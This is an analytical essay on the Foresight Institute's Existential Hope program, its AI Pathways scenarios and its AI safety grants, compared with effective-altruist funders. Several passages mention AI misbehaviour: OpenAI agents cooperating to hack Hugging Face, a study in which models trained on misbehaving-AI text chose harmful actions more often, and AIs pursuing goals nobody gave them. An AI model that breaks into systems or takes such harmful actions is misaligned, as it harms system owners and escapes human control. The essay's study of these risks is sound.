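One forum reader called the prize a poor use of money that could save children or animals. Another replied that spreading ideas has sometimes had extremely high returns, and that the existence of a good charity doesn't make every other use of $10,000 a bad one. The reply is fair, but occasional high returns are a weak basis for making the prize annual, as Foresight wants to do.

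### AI Pathways

The program's most serious work is AI Pathways, published in August 2025. Erkers and Linda Petrini wrote two scenarios for AI up to 2035, based on expert interviews and several rounds of feedback. The Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* presents them as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI".

In the first scenario, Tool AI, developers build systems that are powerful but often narrow and rarely act on their own. Such a tool might compare a million possible antibiotics and recommend twenty. Scientists would then choose which ones to test and order the experiments, whereas an AI agent would order them itself.

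The scenario assumes that tools can provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI, and that developers will choose to build tools instead of agents. The first assumption is plausible, at least in science and medicine. The second is much harder to believe, because a company whose AI runs experiments overnight will outpace a rival whose AI waits for someone to arrive in the morning. The Hugging Face break-in shows that OpenAI, at least, has already chosen to build agents.

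The experts liked the scenario better than other people seem to. A reader of the Foresight Institute's launch post quoted the Tool AI report as saying that nearly every expert interviewed preferred such a future, at least in the near term. The same reader had surveyed the Effective Altruism Forum, where only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents. The user elte replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as a temporary solution that would let society prepare and still build AGI later. That explains some of the difference, since the survey asked about a permanent ban. It also means the scenario postpones the problem of controlling AGI rather than solving it.

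To support people whose jobs disappear, the Tool AI report also proposes national and regional funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. This is more practical than the property rights in space that Miller, Peterson and Duettmann suggested, but the funds would have to be enormous. A $10 trillion fund that pays out 4% a year would give each of 300 million citizens about $1,300 a year. Paying each of them $20,000 a year would take a $150 trillion fund.

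The second scenario is about d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's program of defensive and decentralized technology. It assumes people can coordinate from the bottom up and local systems become cheap enough to pay for themselves. A neighborhood might own solar panels and batteries that earn money by trading electricity. If the main grid fails, the neighborhood disconnects and runs on its own supply. Local farms in containers would supplement large-scale agriculture so a disaster doesn't leave people hungry. One drawback, according to the report, is that rich communities could afford several days of backup power and poor ones could not.

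The same reader objected that batteries are still far too expensive to store days of electricity, and that growing food under artificial light is inefficient. Rough numbers support the first objection. A home that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day would need 90 kilowatt-hours of storage to last three days. Even at $200 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $18,000, and the household might never need them. The reader suggested storing energy by compressing air or pumping water uphill, which are cheaper on a large scale but less local.

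Such objections are a point in the scenario's favor, because they show that it is specific enough for people to find mistakes in it, which "Good Singularity" is not. The program also worked with Metaculus to write questions about milestones in both futures, and offered $5,000 for the best comments. According to Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, the questions stay open until 2030, so forecasters can estimate how likely each milestone is and later find out whether they were right.

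Foresight has not committed to either path. In its autumn 2026 grant call, it asks for ways to control highly capable agents, and a Tool AI world would have few such agents.

### A small community with an audience

The program's work repeatedly involves the same small group of people. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, judged the hackathon, advised on the Tool AI scenario and lectured in the course. Deger Turan spoke at the 2023 meeting, joined a hackathon team and advised on the d/acc scenario. Cotton-Barratt, who helped coin "existential hope", advised on Tool AI. The hackathon's winning team included a Foresight fellow, Jelena Luketina, and Christine Peterson was one of the judges, though this doesn't make the result unfair.

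The program also supports seven fellows a year, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*. One of them, Mahlaqua Mila Noor, wrote about the future of fertility for the newsletter in May 2026. People like these work together and meet repeatedly, so they form a community of perhaps several dozen.

Most other people take part as an audience, and can listen to a podcast in which experts describe the future they hope for. Recent guests include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Existential Hope published twelve newsletter posts between April and mid-June 2026. Eight got fewer than ten likes, and the most popular got 38. Likes are a poor measure, because many people read newsletters by email without clicking anything, but these figures don't suggest a mass following.

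The contests fall somewhere in between, since entrants make something of their own. The course's gallery holds between 73 and 80 worlds, based on its ten pages with eight worlds on each full page. That is a respectable number for a free course, though writing about a world involves much less than working to bring it about.

### Do hopeful pictures change what people build?

The claim that people can't create what they can't imagine is not literally true. Alexander Fleming found penicillin because mold got into a dish of bacteria. The origin of life, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main example of a eucatastrophe, happened before anyone existed to imagine it.

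The weaker claim that a vivid picture makes some projects more likely is more believable. Foresight is good evidence, since it grew out of the picture of molecular machines in Drexler's book. But the book also described the "gray goo" scenario that put many scientists off, and forty years later nobody has built the machines. A vivid picture can attract people to a field without making its problems easier, and a frightening detail may spread faster than the rest of a hopeful picture.

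Psychologists have compared hopeful and fearful messages, though mostly on subjects such as health and careers. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled the results of 127 papers. Frightening messages modestly changed people's attitudes and behavior, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. This is evidence against the idea that gloomy stories just paralyze people.

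Hope can also backfire. In a 2002 study, Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer followed German graduates who were looking for work. Those who expected to find a job did better than average, but those who often daydreamed about getting one received fewer offers. Oettingen's later research suggests that people do better if they picture the goal and then the main obstacle to it.

These studies are about individuals and their own goals, so their findings may not apply to whole technologies. If they do, backcasting and AI Pathways are probably more useful than memes, because they make people think about obstacles, which memes have no room to cover.

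The program has also promoted the stronger theory that stories about AI shape AI itself. In June 2026 it titled a podcast episode with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis "AI acts like a sci-fi villain because we trained it that way". Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained language models on different mixtures of text. Models trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose harmful actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of such choices from 45% to 9%.

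This research helps Foresight's case less than it seems to. The researchers added large amounts of artificial text, whereas a few hundred memes would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of words used to train a leading model. The content also matters, and a story about flying bicycles doesn't teach a model whether to lie to its user. AI companies can also generate millions of suitable stories themselves. A contest could still be useful if it asked for something they lack, such as an unusual and convincing account of an AI that has good reasons to deceive people but doesn't.

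Nobody appears to have measured whether the program changes what people build. Foresight's donation page lists products and the number of prize entries, but has no figures on what people did afterwards.

The program could fairly easily test whether its course leads people to start relevant jobs or projects. It could take 1,000 applicants, admit a random half immediately, and ask the others to wait a year, then count how many in each group had started one. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the second had done so, the difference would be about three times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. The Future of Life Institute has given $485,000 to expand the program, and the survey would cost a small part of that.

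### Optimism and promotion

A collection of hopeful futures can make people underestimate danger even if every scenario in it is possible. A great future has a 5% chance in the table at the start of this section, but every future in the program's gallery is supposed to be good, because contestants set out to write one. Someone who reads fifty of them may conclude that AI usually turns out well, although nobody chose these futures for how likely they are.

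The program is also partly promotional. On its donation page, Foresight calls it a "production studio" that makes "the public case for accelerating beneficial science and safe AI". Foresight raises money for longevity research, and the newsletter runs articles such as "When aging becomes optional". The articles may be accurate, but they are best read as advocacy.

The program replies that its hope is "not just wishful thinking", because it rests on what science and human effort can achieve, and that good outcomes "aren't guaranteed". It also accepts that AI risks get a lot of attention "for good reasons". Its choice of speakers and some of what it publishes support this. Its speakers Russell, Toner and Aguirre are all known for warning about AI. The program's newsletter first published the Cooperative AI Foundation's account of the Seoul workshop, which includes participants' doubts about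 current AI tools for cooperation.

The reply works for AI Pathways, which discusses trade-offs and comes with forecasting questions, but less well for the contests and memes, which reward hope without requiring any estimate of how likely the hoped-for future is. The program could ask each contestant to estimate the likelihood of the world they imagine and describe the most likely way it could go wrong.

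## How does Foresight differ from effective-altruist funders?

Foresight's grants are about as large as those of the smaller funders in the effective altruism (EA) movement, and they often go to the same people. But Foresight has far less money than the movement's largest funder, worries more about concentrated power, and publishes less about its decisions.

The largest effective-altruist funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Long-Term Future Fund was the closest to Foresight in size. It made small grants from 2017 and announced in August 2026 that it was closing.

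### Money and waiting times

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, while Foresight's yearly budget is about $3 million. Foresight has grown, but the gap has widened, with Coefficient's total about 120 times Foresight's in 2024 and probably more than 300 times in 2026.

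Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that is looking for mathematically rigorous ways to align AI. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and another $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs. Foresight would need more than fifty years to give away the full $160 million.

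The Long-Term Future Fund's grants were about the same size as Foresight's, on average. EA Funds, which ran the fund, reports more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each. Foresight's first ten grants averaged $44,000.

Foresight originally advertised quick decisions, but it no longer has an advantage there. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who is setting up an institute to draw other mathematicians into AI safety. Resolution's grant took six weeks. Coefficient gave Tsimerman's grant as an example of its faster decisions, and many applicants surely wait longer. Still, three months is a long time to wait for $50,000 from Foresight.

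| Funder | Yearly total | Grant size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | about $3 million (2026 budget) | usually $30,000–100,000 | about three months |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million (2025) | up to $160 million | 12 days and six weeks in two recent cases |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $10 million (2022 to early 2023) | $43,000 on average | 29 days (median, 2022 to early 2023) |
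| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million (2025) | $16,000 to $2 million | six to eight months for a full round |

### Misaligned AI or concentrated power?

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* told applicants in 2025 to prepare for AI systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them". The two dangers the Foresight Institute names in its autumn 2026 call are "civilization-destroying capabilities" and the centralization of computing, talent and decisions. Most of the safety work it asks for addresses centralization, including computers that people own and ways to control AIs without a central authority.

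If a company built an AI that did exactly what its chief executive wanted, and nobody else had anything like it, a funder that worried only about misalignment could call this a success. For Foresight, it would be close to the worst outcome. But if every town owned an AI, and all of them came from the same flawed training method and pursued goals that nobody chose, people would still be in trouble even though power was spread out. Both concentrated power and misalignment need work, but misalignment seems to deserve the larger share of the money, because an AI that nobody can control would also ruin any plan for sharing power.

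Foresight and effective-altruist funders differ less in their grants than in their statements. Foresight's main figure for the concentration of computing power matches data from Epoch AI, for which Coefficient has recommended $68 million over three years. Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, the kind of multi-agent failure that Foresight wants people to study.

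Foresight and effective-altruist funders are closer on the speed of technology than their reputations suggest. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes an Open Philanthropy program that aims to "safely accelerate growth and innovation". Open Philanthropy also funded David Baker, a chemist who had won a Feynman Prize from Foresight in 2004. Resolution wants to make "the race between rigor and danger" fairer by speeding up safety research, partly through automation, and Foresight has much the same aim.

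Foresight and Coefficient organize their work differently, though. Coefficient keeps its science and global health grants separate from its AI grants, while Foresight funds nanotechnology and longevity in the same call as safety. One Coefficient team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, and its other teams allow for a range of later dates. Foresight asks every applicant, including those who want to emulate a brain, for meaningful progress before AGI. Coefficient's arrangement seems better, since applicants with slow projects can seek funding without exaggerating how soon they will get results.

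### Two funders in between

Jaan Tallinn's giving doesn't belong clearly to either camp. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recruits evaluators with different outlooks, and Tallinn decides how far to follow each of them. SFF says one group, the Freedom Track, looks for ways to "avoid concentrations of authority". The organizers expected this group to direct $2–4 million in 2025, but it directed $13.99 million, or 41% of the round, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. It also accounted for $142,000 of the $175,000 recommended for Foresight that year.

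In 2026 the fund also planned to spend $2–4 million, about as much as Foresight's entire grant budget, on human self-enhancement, partly to help people keep pace with AI. This goal is close to Foresight's interest in brain-computer interfaces. But Tallinn also supports the EA movement's own institutions, and the 2025 round included $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The Future of Life Institute shares the EA funders' alarm about extinction, but it has pushed harder to slow AI down. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Like Foresight, it is interested in good futures, and it funds Existential Hope because it wants "compelling, actionable visions" to guide technology.

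### How much do the grants overlap?

Foresight looks for applicants in the same places as EA funders. Its post *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* announced its hubs on the forum LessWrong, and its *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* appeared on an EA board for jobs and funding. If applicants agree, Foresight may also pass their proposals to Lightcone Commons, whose expected funders include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund.

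At least six of Foresight's past grantees also received recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025:

| Grantee | Work | From Foresight | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | AI safety ideas from the study of living and social systems | not published | $1,014,000 |
| FAR AI | safety research | $107,110 (2024) | $919,000 |
| Metaculus | forecasting | not published | $750,000 |
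| Center for AI Safety (Dan Hendrycks) | safety research and advocacy | not published | $289,000 |
| MATS | training for safety researchers | $70,000 (2024) | $289,000 |
| Sage (AI Digest) | public demonstrations of AI | not published | $170,000 |

Some of the money in the last column is conditional. For example, $994,000 of the PIBBSS recommendation was a pledge to match other people's donations.

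Manifund's *Trace* collects data on AI safety grants from public sources, which should make it easier to compare funders. But it can't include amounts that a funder never publishes.

FAR AI and MATS together received $177,110 from Foresight in 2024, 24% of the total that Foresight's tax return lists for research by named US organizations. Neither organization was neglected. The Long-Term Future Fund had given MATS $316,000 in June 2022, more than a year before Foresight's program began, and Open Philanthropy also funded MATS. These were probably good grants, but a larger funder could easily have made them.

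The Foresight grants that an EA funder is least likely to have made are in fields it wouldn't count as AI safety, such as those for Konrad Kording's plan to measure a worm's neurons, E11 Bio's brain mapping, and Mark Hamalainen of the Longevity Biotech Fellowship. Even so, other funders might have paid for work in these fields. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, which receives its money through a charity called Less Death. EA Funds has opened a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Transformative AI Fund, which will consider a few grants for "flourishing futures", a subject close to Existential Hope.

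Grant lists can't settle whether Foresight fills a funding gap, because they leave out rejected applications. Foresight could ask each grantee which other funders they had approached and what the answers were, then publish the totals. If most of the brain researchers had each been turned down by three other funders, Foresight's claim to fill a gap would be much stronger.

### What the funders publish

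The Long-Term Future Fund set the best example of public reporting. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants over 16 months. It gives the fund's acceptance rate, 37%, along with amounts for nearly all the grants and long explanations for some. The fund left out details for 52 grantees who asked for privacy, but published the total they received, $1.41 million. It also calculated that its new, stricter standard would have ruled out 28% of its earlier grants from 2022.

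The explanations are unusually frank. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, recommended $220,000 for the researcher Alexander Turner despite disagreeing with the direction of Turner's work. Turner had already produced more insight from it than Habryka thought possible, and Habryka wanted to encourage work that might prove him wrong. Linchuan Zhang at first felt shaky about a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold, a prediction market, then felt very good about it, and by June 2023 had "grown more confused" about its value. Donors can use these notes to judge whether to trust the fund managers' thinking.

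Other funders publish less:

| Funder | Amounts | Reasons | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | few, mainly through tax returns | short descriptions of some projects | none on its grants page |
| Coefficient Giving | yes, but generally not for money from its newer donors | general strategy, some grants | yearly reviews with selected successes |
| Long-Term Future Fund | nearly all | detailed for some grants | second thoughts on some grants |
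| Survival and Flourishing Fund | yes, by group of evaluators | usually only "general support" | none in its announcement |
| Future of Life Institute | yes | a short summary | none on its page for the Foresight grant |

Berger warned in 2025 that Coefficient's grants database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organization's work, because the database generally left out money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

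In its funding request on Manifund, the Foresight Institute said the program was most likely to fail by funding weak projects or the wrong areas, and it planned to spend some of the money on evaluating the results. Missed milestones can reveal a weak project, but projects in the wrong area could all finish on time. To find out whether an area was wrong, Foresight would have to write down, for instance, how it expects brain emulation to reduce the risk from AI and by what date, and later check whether that happened.

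Long explanations of grants take time to write, and they can include criticism that a small institute dependent on good relations might not want to publish. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's notes, for example, discusses doubts about a grantee's leadership. But publishing an amount, two sentences of reasoning and a forecast would take a few minutes per grant. Coefficient's staff already practise forecasting what the grants they approve will achieve, and Foresight could at least use the forecasting bot it has paid for.

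### The case for unusual bets

EA funders look for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, meaning that extra work leads to progress. Neglect matters because a $100,000 grant increases funding by 2% in a field that receives $5 million a year, but by only 0.01% in one that receives $1 billion. If everything else is equal, the grant does 200 times as much good in the smaller field.

Small funders may also notice good projects that large ones miss. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of recognizing a strange but excellent idea. With three funders, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8³, or 51%. A fourth lowers that to 41%, but only if it judges independently. If it has the same advisers and reads the same forums as the others, it will mostly miss the same ideas.

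Foresight's staff and friends have spent decades on nanotechnology and secure computing, subjects that few EA grant-makers know well. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* concedes that grant-makers rarely know a field deeply unless they have years of earlier experience in it, which makes it hard to commit to overlooked or "low status" ideas.

The same announcement gives legal trouble as a reason for closing. Some of the most exciting grants went to individuals or companies, and these created extra work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Foresight also makes such grants, for example to the companies Midfield Security and Neurotrust. The new Transformative AI Fund can still support individuals and companies, but it is useful to have an institute that is used to the paperwork.

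Independence also matters politically to anyone who fears concentrated power. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. If a few people at one organization misjudge a line of research, the researchers pursuing it may struggle to find money anywhere.

A separate funder could also keep projects going if the large ones ran short of money. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely it is that the value or revenue of leading AI companies will fall by something like 80% within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of money tied up in AI. One commenter thought the chance was about 10% or higher. Foresight offers limited protection against such a fall because it received recommendations from both donors in 2026.

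### The case for giving elsewhere

The 200-fold advantage disappears if the small field is 200 times less likely to help. A field may be neglected because other funders looked at it and decided it wouldn't work, or wouldn't work in time. If human brain emulation has a 0.5% chance of arriving before AGI and is useless afterwards, that alone cancels the advantage. Security by design is more likely to help in time, since each improvement is useful as soon as people install it.

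Donors who want to support small, early projects also have alternatives now. The Transformative AI Fund usually gives less than $150,000, takes applications at any time, and has promised quarterly reports that explain some of its grants. It started with about $1 million and says it could use several times as much. It doesn't have a track record yet, but the subjects it funds are closer to the center of AI safety than nanotechnology is.

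Lightcone Commons may be an even stronger competitor. Its funders can back individuals, companies and charities, and none of them can block another's grant, so an unusual project needs only one willing funder. When two funders like the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. The platform and its evaluators charge 5% on top of the grants, so a donor with $100,000 could give about $95,000 to projects, compared with $80,000 under the split Foresight proposed on Manifund. But the donor has to do more of the work. The founder recommends about ten hours of reading for funders who don't yet know which evaluators to trust.

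More money is also coming. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, with much of the early spending going toward a good transition to advanced AI. If even a small part of this reaches safety research, another $3 million a year will make little difference. But EA Funds concludes that small grants will still matter, because new donors will need organizations to support and most organizations start with a small check. That argument supports Foresight's grants to new groups much more than its grants to well-known professors.

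Skilled grant-makers may become scarcer than money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people do this work. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each directs an average of $17–33 million. Someone who ran Foresight's whole program alone would direct less than a fifth of that. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time, so a good judge of AI safety projects could probably achieve more there than at Foresight. A good judge of molecular machines or secure kernels might not, because a large funder with no program in those fields would have little use for that knowledge.
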